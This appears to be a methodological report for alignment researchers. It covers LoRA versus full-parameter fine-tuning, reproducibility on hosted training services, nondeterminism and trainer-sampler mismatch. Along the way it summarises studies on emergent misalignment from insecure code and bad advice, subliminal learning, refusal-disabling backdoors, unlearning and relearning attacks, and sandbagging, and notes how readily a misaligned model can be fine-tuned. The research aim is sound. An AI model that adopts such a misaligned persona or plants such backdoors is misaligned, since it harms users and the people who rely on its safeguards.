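In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab claimed that LoRA learns as efficiently as full-parameter training and reaches the same final performance if the adapters cover all layers, especially the MLP layers that hold most of the parameters, and have enough parameters to store the information in the data. The company trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate for each setup. It compared the loss in supervised training and the share of maths problems solved in reinforcement learning, where even rank 1 matched full-parameter training. LoRA did worse on datasets too large for the adapter and, in some experiments, with large batches. These measurements did not cover behaviour on subjects outside the training data. Two models can give the same probability to held-out answers of the kind they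 trained on and still respond differently to questions about something else. Later comparisons of misalignment and unlearning have found differences of this sort.

### Insecure code in a 32-billion-parameter model

Jan Betley and colleagues first reported emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on narrowly bad data, in models they had fine-tuned on code with security holes. The training examples didn't mention the holes or state a harmful intent, yet the models expressed misogyny or a wish to destroy humanity when answering questions unrelated to code.

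Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, tested whether the effect depends on the training method. They trained the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-32B on either 6,000 insecure programs or 6,000 safe answers to the same coding requests. They did this with both LoRA and full-parameter training, and repeated the comparison with four random seeds. Both methods used the same data, prompt format and starting weights, and each run made a single pass over the data.

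The adapters used rank-stabilised LoRA, which multiplies BA by α/√r instead of α/r. The rank r was 32, α was 64, and the learning rate was 0.00001. One GB10, the chip in Nvidia's DGX Spark desktop computer, could run the adapter training. Full-parameter training used a learning rate of 0.00002 and needed eight H100s, the most the team could get.

Each model then answered each of eight open questions 100 times. A judge model scored the answers for alignment and coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 on alignment and at least 50 on coherence. The judge's misalignment labels matched GPT-4o's on 97.8% of 678 answers. The table gives the share of misaligned answers after training on insecure code and the difference from the secure-code control in percentage points, with its 95% confidence interval.

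| Model | LoRA | LoRA, difference | Full | Full, difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 3.41% | +3.31 (0.84 to 6.28) | 0.34% | +0.16 (−0.06 to 0.47) |
| Base | 1.84% | +1.41 (0.47 to 2.78) | 0.06% | −0.03 (−0.28 to 0.16) |

The instruct model gave a misaligned answer about once in 30 answers with LoRA and once in 300 with full-parameter training. All the full-parameter runs stayed near zero. The adapter runs varied more, and one seed gave only one misaligned answer out of 251 coherent prose answers, so a researcher who trains one adapter on a hosted service could easily miss the effect.

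The learning rates were less unfair to LoRA than they look. LoRA got half the full-parameter rate instead of the usual ten times, but its scaling factor was 64/√32 = 11.3, whereas Tinker's is 1 at rank 32. The size of the first updates depends on the product of the scaling factor and the learning rate, so these adapters started about as fast as a Tinker run at 0.00011, between five and six times the full-parameter rate. Drake and Eberstadt also tried full-parameter rates from 0.00001 to 0.00005 and up to three passes over the data, and misalignment among coherent prose answers never rose above 1.6%. A similar search over LoRA's settings would make the comparison stronger.

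The effect was larger at lower ranks:

| Rank | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% |

These figures come from one seed per rank, which is why the rate at rank 32 differs from the one above. A researcher who doubled Tinker's default rank of 32 might conclude that the effect had almost disappeared. Misalignment also varied with model size, staying at or below about 2% at every rank on the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, so a researcher running a cheap pilot on a small model would have found little of it.

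### Why an adapter might learn something different

Drake and Eberstadt explain the difference with a "persona" direction in the model's activations, which is the mean activation on misaligned answers minus the mean on aligned ones. They measure the cosine between this direction and the change in activations after training. The cosine is +0.17 for a rank-1 adapter, +0.11 at rank 32 and +0.05 at rank 64, but −0.10 after full-parameter training. A random direction gives about zero. Full-parameter training on secure code also moved the model away from the persona, so this movement comes from the training method rather than the bad data.

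Before training, pushing the activations toward the persona lowers the loss on insecure code with a slope of −0.52, compared with −0.37 for secure code and about zero for a random direction. After full-parameter training, the slope on insecure code is only −0.004. The researchers' explanation is that a low-rank adapter has too little freedom to build a separate mechanism for writing insecure code, so it strengthens an existing persona that also writes such code. Full-parameter training, they say, builds the separate mechanism and does not rely on the persona.

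They also looked for signs that full-parameter training first strengthens the persona and later suppresses it. Misalignment did not exceed 0.75% at any of eight points during training, although the model was already learning to write insecure code. This fits their explanation well.

Another, less convincing test penalized distance from the original weights to see whether full-parameter training avoids the persona because it changes the weights so much. Misalignment stayed between 0.12% and 1.12%. However, at the two strongest penalties the model stopped writing insecure code altogether, so those runs provide little evidence about how it would learn the task with smaller weight changes.

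Even a rank-1 adapter seems to have enough storage for the task, so the difference that this explanation attributes to "capacity" more likely comes from which solution training reaches first. A rank-1 adapter on all linear layers of Qwen2.5-32B has about 8.4 million parameters, calculated from the model's published dimensions. Under the rule of one parameter per answer token, the 6,000 programs would have to average 1,400 tokens each to fill it, which is long for a single function. Similarly, Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA's disadvantage with large batches did not depend on rank. The company suspects that training the product BA is harder for the optimizer than training W directly.

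### Harmful advice and the choice of loss

Full-parameter training does not prevent misalignment when the data is more openly harmful. When Drake and Eberstadt trained all the weights of the 32-billion-parameter models on 7,049 pieces of bad medical advice, about 22% of answers were misaligned, compared with 1% after good medical advice. The rate was 24% on a 7-billion-parameter model. Training on risky financial advice gave a rate of 13.9%, and dangerous sports advice gave 6.4%, although both had higher independent ratings for explicit harmfulness than the medical advice.

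They did not train an adapter on the medical data, but Soligo, Turner and colleagues misaligned a model by training rank-1 LoRA adapters on such data, as described earlier. A group that needs a broadly misaligned model to audit can therefore fine-tune one on harmful advice through a hosted service and expect a strong effect.

Training on insecure code has less predictable effects from one model to another. Miles Wang and colleagues used it to misalign GPT-4o through full fine-tuning, the method that failed on Qwen2.5-32B. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that insecure code lies closer to broad misalignment in GPT-4o's representations, but they can't measure this. When they trained Gemma-2-27B on insecure code, the model wrote about twice as much insecure code as the control, but it gave misaligned answers only 1.7% of the time, compared with 0.5% for the control.

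The loss function can also matter, even when every model gets an adapter. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) studied subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher's misalignment from apparently harmless data. The study trained LoRA adapters on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the student imitates the teacher's answers. In off-policy distillation, the student trains on the same answers but learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher only scores the tokens.

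On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the teachers gave misaligned answers to 83.3% of the test prompts, and the original model did so for 6.7%. The students' rate was 57.6% with supervised fine-tuning, 67.2% with on-policy distillation and 71.5% with off-policy distillation. Askin and colleagues used the same prompts, batch size and number of steps for each method, but tuned the learning rate separately. When the prompts were maths problems, the students' rate was only about 25% to 32%.

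Tinker can run the supervised and on-policy methods exactly but can only approximate off-policy distillation, which needs the whole vocabulary. The on-policy result is still the more worrying one for a group that filters its training data, because removing misaligned student answers before each update did not reduce the final misalignment rate on Qwen3-14B. The experiments include no full-parameter runs, so they provide evidence only about adapters.

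### Defences against emergent misalignment

Drake and Eberstadt tested two defences on adapters trained on insecure code. The first, inoculation, adds text to each training prompt to present the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise. Misalignment fell from 4.75% to zero in the instruct model and from 4.3% to 1.0% in the base model. Inoculation changes only the prompts, so it works with any hosted service.

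The second defence removes the persona direction from the activations during training. This left 2.0% of coherent prose answers misaligned, compared with 5.1% when the researchers removed a random direction instead. A related intervention had the opposite effect. Steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from the persona during full-parameter training on bad medical advice raised misalignment from about 24% to 50%, with similar results on all three seeds.

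The researchers attribute this reversal to the data. But the experiments also differ in training method, model size and the exact intervention, so any of these could have contributed. The adapter result is therefore not a reliable guide for a developer who plans to train all the weights. Neither version can run through the documented training calls of Tinker, Fireworks or Baseten, because both change activations during training.

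### Backdoors, unlearning and safety training

A backdoor makes a model misbehave only when its prompt contains a trigger. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports that BackdoorLLM, a collection of backdoor attacks, uses LoRA for all those that work through training data, while the Sleeper Agents study used full fine-tuning. The paper uses both methods to train the same backdoor, which switches off refusals. Its LoRA recipe uses rank 8 and makes five passes over the data, while its full fine-tuning recipe makes three. The LoRA learning rate is 20 times as high.

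The choice between adapter and full-parameter training matters most for detectors that compare a model's weights before and after training. A LoRA update always has low rank, whereas full-parameter training can spread its change over many directions. A detector that looks for a few dominant directions may therefore work on adapters but fail on models trained with full-parameter updates. A detector that uses only the model's answers is less likely to depend on the training method, though the two methods could still produce different behaviour.

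Unlearning methods are meant to remove specific knowledge from a model. *DualOptim+* (2026) applies rank-8 LoRA to Llama 2 and compares it with full-parameter unlearning on TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors. The gap between the methods widens as the share of data to forget grows from 1% to 10%, which the paper attributes to the adapter's limited freedom. LoRA preserves more of the knowledge the model should keep. *LUNE* (2025), by contrast, reports better forgetting and general ability with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, but it tests a LoRA method that it proposes itself, so an independent comparison would be more persuasive.

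Full-parameter unlearning can also fail badly on a small dataset. *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) tested an existing method, IDK Tuning, on a model that handles images and text. On material it was meant to retain, the model scored about 0.1 or below after full-parameter training, but between 0.55 and 0.73 after LoRA training. Testing the method on a hosted service that trains only LoRA adapters would have made it look much safer.

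Other unlearning results hold for both full-parameter and LoRA training. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) finds that unlearning mostly changes the dominant components of a model's activations, and that later training restores these components most fully. The pattern appears with both methods, including LoRA at ranks 8, 16, 32 and 64, for each of four unlearning losses. A researcher could therefore study it with some confidence using adapters trained on a hosted service and then downloaded.

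In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), training a LoRA adapter restored forgotten knowledge faster and more effectively than full-parameter training, even in models that had unlearned it through full-parameter training. An attack restricted to adapters is therefore a serious test of unlearning. Tinker can't run this attack on a model unlearned through full-parameter training, because it can't load a user's own full-parameter model. A researcher using Tinker would have to unlearn with an adapter and then continue training that adapter, which may give a different result.

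Safety training with adapters tends to preserve a model's other abilities. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that LoRA makes reasoning models safer without the "safety tax", the loss of reasoning ability that safety training can cause. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) finds that LoRA reduces general performance less than full-parameter training does on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. LoRA nevertheless changed the weights more in most layers, so the smaller loss does not simply mean that it trained the model less.

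Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's existing safeguards, and here too LoRA may do less harm than full fine-tuning. *SPQR* (2025) finds this in image generators fine-tuned on harmless data, with more damage as the rank rises from 4 to 16. Language models may behave differently, but if they follow the same pattern, a study on Tinker would underestimate how much safety a developer loses by fine-tuning all the weights.

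### Which adapter settings a researcher can change

A paper on test-time training reported in May 2026 that Tinker exposed only the rank, the learning rate and the number of steps. Thinking Machines' *tinker.types.LoraConfig* lists a few more options:

| Setting | Control on Tinker |
|---|---|
| Rank | Yes |
| Random seed for the adapter's starting weights | Yes |
| Layers | On or off for attention, MLP and unembedding layers |
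| Scaling factor α | Not in the configuration |
| Dropout | Not in the configuration |
| Optimizer | AdamW or Dimuon |

The layer switches apply to whole groups, so a researcher can leave out all the attention layers but can't put an adapter on layer 20 alone. That rules out exact replications of the nine-adapter experiment by Soligo, Turner and colleagues and of the single rank-1 adapter design (α = 256) in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026). The second design in *An Emergent Mirage* is much easier to reproduce because it puts rank-32 adapters (α = 64) on all target modules. Under the usual α/r scaling, the adapter's output is multiplied by 256 in the rank-1 design and by 2 in the rank-32 design, so the two differ in more than rank.

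A researcher can partly compensate for the missing α by adjusting the learning rate. Thinking Machines Lab shows that changing the learning rates of A and B and the starting size of A can exactly offset a change in α. A user who can set only one learning rate can match the size of the first updates but not how quickly A changes later. To imitate Drake and Eberstadt's rank-32 adapters on Tinker, a researcher could start with a learning rate of about 0.00011 and try a few values on either side.

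Dropout randomly sets part of an adapter's input to zero during training to reduce overfitting. Tinker doesn't offer it, so a study that used dropout can't be reproduced exactly there. The difference could matter when training makes several passes over a small dataset.

Dimuon is Thinking Machines' optimizer for LoRA. In the company's supervised tests, it reached a lower loss in fewer steps than AdamW, and in reinforcement learning the two performed about equally. Thinking Machines recommends a learning rate for Dimuon 10 to 100 times higher than for AdamW, and users can't change optimizers after creating the training client. Training that reaches a lower loss may not produce the same side effects, so AdamW is the safer choice for repeating an older alignment experiment.

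Fireworks and Together AI can train some models at full rank, which avoids these limits. Before moving an adapter script to either service, researchers should check that the service accepts any settings the script uses for α, dropout or individual layers.

### When to repeat an experiment at full rank

Training only an adapter is enough to show that a behaviour is possible. If a Tinker run produces a model that deceives its users, other researchers can study that model, whatever full-parameter training would have produced. Comparisons between datasets are also valid for LoRA training, which many developers use.

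Researchers need to take more care when they claim that some data is safe or that a defence has no side effects, or when they estimate how often a behaviour will occur in models whose developers train all the weights. The insecure-code result shows that adapters can exaggerate a danger, while the unlearning and safety results suggest that they can hide one, so no single correction factor would fix both errors.

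Training adapters at several ranks is a cheap first check. If the behaviour changes sharply between ranks 8 and 64, it will probably differ again at full rank. Similar behaviour across ranks is some evidence that full-parameter training would give the same result, but not proof, because full-parameter training moved Qwen2.5-32B away from the persona while every adapter moved it closer.

For the full-parameter run, the researcher should use the same base model and data but search for a new learning rate. Comparing the models when they have learned the narrow task equally well also helps, because otherwise a difference in misalignment might only mean that one model learned more. With 800 answers per model, the rates Drake and Eberstadt found for the instruct model would give about 27 misaligned answers with LoRA and 3 with full-parameter training, so a test with 50 answers would be far too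 small. An inexpensive full-parameter job on an 8-billion-parameter model would not help with this question, since the effect was absent in the smaller Qwen models.

The largest gap is in reinforcement learning, because the alignment comparisons above that include full-parameter runs all use supervised training or unlearning losses. Thinking Machines Lab's maths experiments suggest that a low-rank adapter can earn as much reward as full-parameter training, but they did not test whether a model that learns to cheat on software tests also becomes dishonest elsewhere. A group that finds such an effect on Tinker would have good reason to repeat at least one run with full-parameter training before claiming that the effect applies to reinforcement learning in general.

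## Whether a hosted run can be repeated

Someone who repeats an experiment may want identical numbers from identical code, the same finding from a fresh run, or the ability to repeat the experiment a year later. Hosted services rarely give identical numbers, because other customers' traffic affects the arithmetic. Fresh runs are easy and often cheap, and for most alignment claims they are better evidence than identical numbers. Repeating the experiment a year later depends on whether the provider still offers the base model. Tinker removed nineteen models on a single day, about eight months after its launch.

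### Why identical requests can get different answers

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. In bfloat16, neighboring numbers between 256 and 512 are 2 apart. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. If the program adds the two ones first, the result is 258. GPUs usually keep more digits than bfloat16 does while adding, which makes the errors smaller. But each output of a layer is a sum of thousands of products, and the order of addition still affects the last digits.

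Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, explains that the order varies with the size of the batch, the set of requests that a server processes together. Kernels, the small programs that run on a GPU, split long sums differently for small and large batches to keep all the cores busy. On a shared service, a request's numbers therefore depend on how many other requests arrive at about the same time. GPU cores finishing in an unpredictable order, which people often blame, are mostly not the cause in sampling. When the company repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same input, every result was the same to the last bit.

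The company tested this by giving Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token. It got 80 different completions. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

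Mixture-of-experts models can turn a tiny rounding error into a large one. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a router scores the experts and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts are nearly tied for the last selected spot, a difference in the final digit of a score can change which one is chosen, and different weights then process the token.

*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how load affects models' outputs on GSM8K by serving its 1,319 school maths problems 8 at a time, 64 at a time and all at once, always at temperature 0. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. On Llama-3.1-70B, a dense model, the text changed on 484 problems and the final answer on 16. The Qwen model's accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, so load hardly matters for an average score. It matters more to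 someone studying one transcript in which a model appears to plan a deception, since the same prompt may never produce that transcript again. Such transcripts are worth saving as token IDs with their log-probabilities.

Training adds another source of variation because the backward pass of attention often uses atomic additions. These happen in whatever order the cores finish, so even identical batches can give slightly different gradients. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) names these additions as a common cause of nondeterministic training, and DeepSeek wrote its own kernels to avoid them.

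### What exact repetition costs

A group with its own GPUs can repeat a reinforcement learning run exactly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the addition of batch-invariant kernels to SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. In 50 trials of one test on Qwen3-8B, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs and the deterministic mode produced one. Two full reinforcement learning runs on that model gave identical curves. Those runs also required deterministic settings in the trainer, fixed settings for communication between GPUs, and an older attention kernel whose backward pass was repeatable. At that time the method covered only dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

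Deterministic sampling was 34% slower on average in LMSYS's tests. On a shared service, it would also slow other customers' requests. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a case in which one request for deterministic output forces the whole batch onto slower kernels and cuts throughput by 56%. Providers therefore have little reason to offer deterministic sampling on shared machines.

Making outputs repeatable may not slow inference as much as it used to. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a repeatable shape so that it can keep using most of the fast kernels. Detent also keeps fast kernels, but fixes the values that SGLang and similar programs use to choose among them. Xin and colleagues report a delay per token 4–17% above normal, compared with 67% to more than tenfold for existing deterministic modes. These are the developers' own measurements. The outputs match only within one deployment, with the same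 model, hardware and tuned settings, so a service that replaced its GPUs would still lose exact repeatability.

Fireworks AI says it uses batch-invariant kernels and deterministic sums for supported mixture-of-experts models. It presents them as a way to keep the trainer and sampler in agreement, but does not promise that customers can repeat a run bit for bit.

### Which seeds a user can set

Tinker, the Thinking Machines service, lets the user set the seed for the adapter's random starting values when creating a LoRA training client, and Baseten accepts a seed in the equivalent call. The user's own code determines the order of the training examples and the choice of prompts, so the user can fix both completely. Tinker's call for creating the client has no setting for deterministic arithmetic.

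A sampling seed would not guarantee identical rollouts. The sampler chooses each token by drawing a random number and finding which token's share of the probability it falls in. The seed fixes the random number, but rounding errors can shift the probabilities enough for the same number to select a different token. If this happened to one token in 10,000, 18% of 2,000-token rollouts (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰) would change somewhere, and everything after the change could differ. In the reinforcement learning experiment priced earlier, which has 1,024 rollouts per step, about 185 rollouts would differ in the first step. That would change the next update and all later rollouts.

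Other customers' settings can also change the output from a fixed sampling seed. When Xin and colleagues tested seeded rollouts in SGLang's deterministic mode, outputs changed in all 20 cases where one other request in the batch used temperature 0 or a cut-off on unlikely tokens. Outputs stayed the same when every request used a nonzero temperature and no cut-off, but a customer of a shared service can't enforce that.

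### When trainer and sampler disagree

In reinforcement learning, rounding also causes a problem within a single run, called the trainer-sampler mismatch. The sampler and trainer compute different log-probabilities for the same tokens, even with identical weights, because they group their sums differently. The sampler generates tokens one at a time, while the trainer processes the finished response at once.

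The mismatch adds up over a long response. Suppose the sampler gives every token a log-probability 0.001 nats higher than the trainer does. Each probability is off by only 0.1%, but over 2,000 tokens the gap is

2,000 × 0.001 = 2 nats, and e² ≈ 7.4

so the sampler considers the response 7.4 times as likely as the trainer does. This happens only if the gap is consistent. Independent errors of the same size, as often positive as negative, would leave a typical total of 0.001 × √2,000 = 0.045 nats, a difference of about 5%.

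Actual mismatches do have a consistent part. Researchers measure mismatches by the KL divergence, which is the sampler's log-probability minus the trainer's, averaged over tokens the sampler generates. The true average can't be negative, because the sampler more often picks tokens to which it assigns a higher probability than the trainer does. In one of Thinking Machines Lab's runs, the KL divergence stayed at about 0.001 per token. For a 2,000-token response, the average gap is therefore about 2 nats, as in the example, although individual responses vary widely.

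Mixture-of-experts models have larger gaps. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used SGLang to answer 2,048 maths problems and then recomputed the probabilities with Megatron, a training program. About 10% of the routers chose different experts in the two programs, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The table gives the KL divergence they measured and what it implies for a 2,000-token response.

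| Model | KL per token | Average gap over 2,000 tokens | Probability ratio at that gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, dense | 0.00064 | 1.3 nats | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, mixture of experts | 0.00154 | 3.1 nats | 22 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, trainer reuses the sampler's experts | 0.00075 | 1.5 nats | 4.5 |

Ma and colleagues' responses averaged nearly 10,000 tokens. At that length, the average gap for the mixture-of-experts model would be about 15 nats.

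A mismatch biases the gradient, because the trainer learns from responses that a slightly different model generated. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that weighting each response by the probability ratio for the whole response removes the bias. But these ratios vary so much that a few responses can dominate an update. Correcting each token separately, as Tinker's `importance_sampling` does, is less noisy but leaves some bias. Neither correction removes what the paper calls the deployment gap: training optimizes the weights for the trainer's computation, but the researcher evaluates responses generated by the sampler. If the researcher downloads the adapter and tests it on a rented GPU, a third program generates the responses.

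Sometimes the run fails altogether. When Thinking Machines Lab trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model without correcting for the mismatch, the reward collapsed partway through, around when the KL divergence spiked. Training went smoothly with the correction, or when the trainer and sampler gave bitwise identical results. Xin and colleagues saw a similar collapse with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its reward fell from 0.733 at step 299 to 0.436 at step 500, and its score on a maths competition fell from 29.2% to 8.5%. With identical arithmetic in both programs, the reward rose to 0.843.

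In an alignment experiment, such a collapse could be mistaken for a finding. A model that suddenly stops solving problems might seem to be sandbagging, or hiding an ability on purpose. Logging the KL divergence alongside the reward helps distinguish a collapse from sandbagging.

### The remedies and who has tested them

Qi and colleagues recommend switching from bfloat16 to FP16, another two-byte format. The next number after 1 is about 1.001 in FP16 and 1.008 in bfloat16, so the two programs' rounding errors are smaller with FP16. FP16 covers a narrower range of sizes, so the trainer has to scale up very small gradients to keep them from becoming zero. Training was more stable with FP16 across several algorithms and model families, including LoRA runs. Tinker's call for creating a training client has no option for the number format, so its users can't switch to FP16 themselves.

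Giving the trainer and sampler the same kernels removes the mismatch between their log-probabilities. In a 100-step run, Xin and colleagues found that an ordinary trainer exactly reproduced between 1.0% and 47.7% of the sampler's log-probabilities. A trainer with the sampler's kernels and settings reproduced all of them, and generating each token took only 3% longer.

Mixture-of-experts models can also use expert replay, in which the sampler records the experts it chose for each token and the trainer uses the same ones. Ma and colleagues found that this halved the KL divergence and made large discrepancies ten times rarer, while slowing training by 3.45%. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls replay the most important change for stable reinforcement learning that is specific to mixture-of-experts models. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes open-source training software with the same feature,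 notes that replay does nothing for a dense model.

All of these tests used the researchers' own installations. Customers of the hosted services mostly have to rely on the providers' claims. Fireworks AI says that it matches number formats and kernels, replays expert choices, and continually measures the KL divergence between trainer and sampler, but its announcement gives no values. Together AI says that its trainer matches the sampler's output precision and replays experts on supported models. An illustration on its website shows trainer and sampler log-probabilities for seven tokens of code, with gaps of at most 0.003 nats, but this is advertising rather than a measurement. Together AI's xorl also has expert replay, and anyone can inspect its code.

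StableReinforce (`stable_reinforce`) tries to keep training stable without removing the mismatch. Thinking Machines says it worked in the company's own tests, both when the numerics differed and when the rollouts came from older weights. Its interface may still change, so a researcher using it for a long study should save the exact version of the client software.

Customers can measure the mismatch between sampling and training by comparing the log-probabilities that the `sample` and `forward_backward` calls return in Thinking Machines' Tinker. Baseten provides a helper function that logs the KL divergence. On Tinker, generating and scoring 100 rollouts of 2,000 tokens each from Qwen3-8B would cost about 24 cents. Those 200,000 tokens would be enough to estimate a true KL divergence of 0.001 to within about 10%, because the per-token gaps in log-probability would typically vary by about √(2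 × 0.001) = 0.045 nats.

For this test, the rollouts should come from the trainer's current weights, because otherwise the result includes the effect of training on outdated rollouts. Thinking Machines Lab's *RL Hyperparameters* describes an asynchronous mode that deliberately uses outdated rollouts to save time. Researchers who want fewer sources of variation can leave it off.

### Getting the same finding from a fresh run

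Repeating a run exactly, even on a perfectly deterministic service, does not show that a finding is general, because the copy reproduces any chance effects in the original. Researchers need new runs with different seeds to show that.

*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) shows that single training runs can mislead. Its team first trained a 7-billion-parameter model with LoRA on four amounts of data, using seed 42 each time. The error rate fell from 4.9% to 3.5% as the dataset grew, which suggested that more data helped. When the team repeated the training with three new seeds at each size, the average error rates were 3.97%, 4.03%, 4.07% and 4.07%, which showed no benefit from more data.

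The usual error bars reflect only the limited number of test questions, not the variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained the same recipe several times, changing only the seed for the adapter and the data order. The variance between runs was about twice the variance from sampling test questions. If the same holds elsewhere, the total variance is about three times the sampling variance, and the error bars should be about 1.7 (√3) times as long.

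A very large effect can be convincing without many seeds. *The learner who does not learn* (2026), a study of AI tutors, trained each condition once and did not fix the training seed. The failure it reports occurred in 100% of cases at every LoRA rank, and also on 200 cases outside the training set, so a lucky run is unlikely to explain it. The team released the adapters, datasets and scoring code, so others can reproduce every reported analysis exactly, but not the training.

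The number of runs limits what a group can claim. If all n runs show an effect, then with 95% confidence it occurs in at least a fraction 0.05^(1/n) of such runs. That lower bound is only 37% after three successes in three runs, and 74% after ten in ten. Ten small fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-8B cost about $13 on Tinker, so cost is little reason to stop at one. For a $4,464 reinforcement learning run on Qwen3.8-27B, it may be more realistic to repeat the main condition twice and describe the result as preliminary.

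Running the same seed twice also helps, because it shows how much the service itself varies. If the two runs are much more alike than runs with different seeds, a researcher comparing two datasets can use the same seeds for both to cancel some of the noise. If they differ as much as runs with different seeds do, matching seeds doesn't reduce the noise.

### When the provider retires the base model

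On June 12, 2026, Tinker retired eleven Qwen models, all six of its Llama models, one DeepSeek model and one Kimi model. Thinking Machines says users can no longer train or sample from retired models. The retired models include Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, the model Redwood Research had trained for AI control during Tinker's private beta. Anyone repeating that work on Tinker after that date would have to use a different model.

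Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Deprecations* lists a replacement for each model, but many are poor substitutes in a scientific comparison. The suggested replacement for Llama-3.2-1B is Qwen3.5-9B-Base, which comes from another developer and has about nine times as many parameters. Even models from the same family can behave differently. Training on insecure code misaligned the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model but had almost no effect on the smaller versions. A researcher who repeated an experiment on a replacement model and found no effect would therefore not know whether the original result was wrong.

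The replacement models may not last long either. Thinking Machines suggested Qwen3.6-27B to users of Qwen3-32B, and as one of two options to users of Llama-3.3-70B. Its November price list marked Qwen3.6-27B as "Retiring October 23", just over four months after the June retirements, but still included it among the trainable models. Either the company had kept the model longer than planned or the list was out of date.

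The company's two lists also give different retirement dates for Kimi-K2.5. *Model Deprecations*, which predates the retirements, schedules it for June 12 along with the nineteen others, while the price list, compiled later, gives July 12. The July date is therefore probably correct, and the model seems to have received an extra month.

Thinking Machines Lab says it retires a model mainly when a better version in the same family is available or when usage is very low. Both are likely to affect researchers, who often keep using an old model so that their results are comparable with earlier papers. The company aims to announce retirements by email and in its documentation but promises no minimum notice. It advises users to "avoid building hard dependencies on any specific model", which is reasonable advice for people building products, but researchers studying a particular model can't follow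 it.

Nebius, a cloud company that also runs open-weight models, has a more specific retirement policy, but not a more generous one. A model usually works for seven days after Nebius announces its retirement, and then requests return errors. The policy sets no separate period for training. A week is enough to finish a short run and download the adapters, but not to repeat a study for a reviewer. Neither Fireworks AI's announcement of its Training API nor Together AI's description of its training loop gives a notice period, so a group that needs one should ask for it in writing. Providers can also withdraw training methods, as Fireworks did with its managed reinforcement learning in October.

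### Changes while the model stays the same

A provider can also change its machines without changing the model's name. Thinking Machines Lab says that in Tinker's first year it moved the service to newer GPUs twice with no downtime, rewrote kernels for training and sampling, and installed updates without pausing anyone's runs. According to the company's own work on nondeterminism, results can change with the GPU or the version of PyTorch. A long run could therefore start on one set of numerics and finish on another, and its owner might not know.

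Ordinary tests of new kernels would not necessarily prevent this, because a new kernel can be accurate enough to pass and still round differently from the old one. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), which studies AI agents that write faster kernels, points out that agreement with a reference calculation does not guarantee the same bits at every batch size.

Researchers can watch for such changes by measuring the base model's log-probabilities each week on the same ten texts of about 1,000 tokens. Repeating the measurement several times on the first day shows the normal variation, and a later jump well outside it suggests that the provider has changed something. Each measurement costs less than a cent on Qwen3-8B. If the jump comes in the middle of a comparison, the safest course is to rerun the earlier condition.

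### Moving the experiment elsewhere

A group that downloads its adapter can keep using the finished model after the service retires it, as long as the base weights remain public. But the adapter alone is not enough to repeat the training or to continue the run exactly where it stopped.

A group can train again on a Tinker-compatible service that has the same base model, but the services' interfaces differ in detail. Baseten's call for creating a training client has no switches for choosing attention, MLP or unembedding layers, so a script that uses them needs changes. Fireworks AI describes the sampling client in its service client as "Tinker-shaped", but on dedicated machines it depends on a deployment that Fireworks' software manages.

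With an open-source server, the group also controls the versions. AgentScope's *Chat Supervised Fine-Tuning (SFT)* shows TuFT, a server that accepts Tinker's client software, running on two local A100s. The user mainly has to change the server's address. SkyRL, an open-source reinforcement learning project, has a similar server, though one version took only the rank and the seed from the client, and the server's configuration set which layers were adapted. With Twinkle's *Tinker Client*, the user selects a chat template by name and converts the examples to Tinker's format. Together AI's *Client SDK Overview* describes calls for xorl that closely resemble Tinker's but use different loss names and training-data fields.

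A group can store the server's software in a container, a file that preserves all the program versions, and run it again years later. The most practical way to repeat a run exactly is to combine this container with SGLang's deterministic mode, matching trainer settings and the same type of GPU. The group then needs hardware again, which is manageable for an 8-billion-parameter model but much harder for one the size of Inkling 2 Small.

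The same code can run different experiments on two services, because the services may differ in the base model's revision or number format, the chat template, the loss formula, the layers adapted and the LoRA scaling factor α. The same seed can also produce different starting values in different software.

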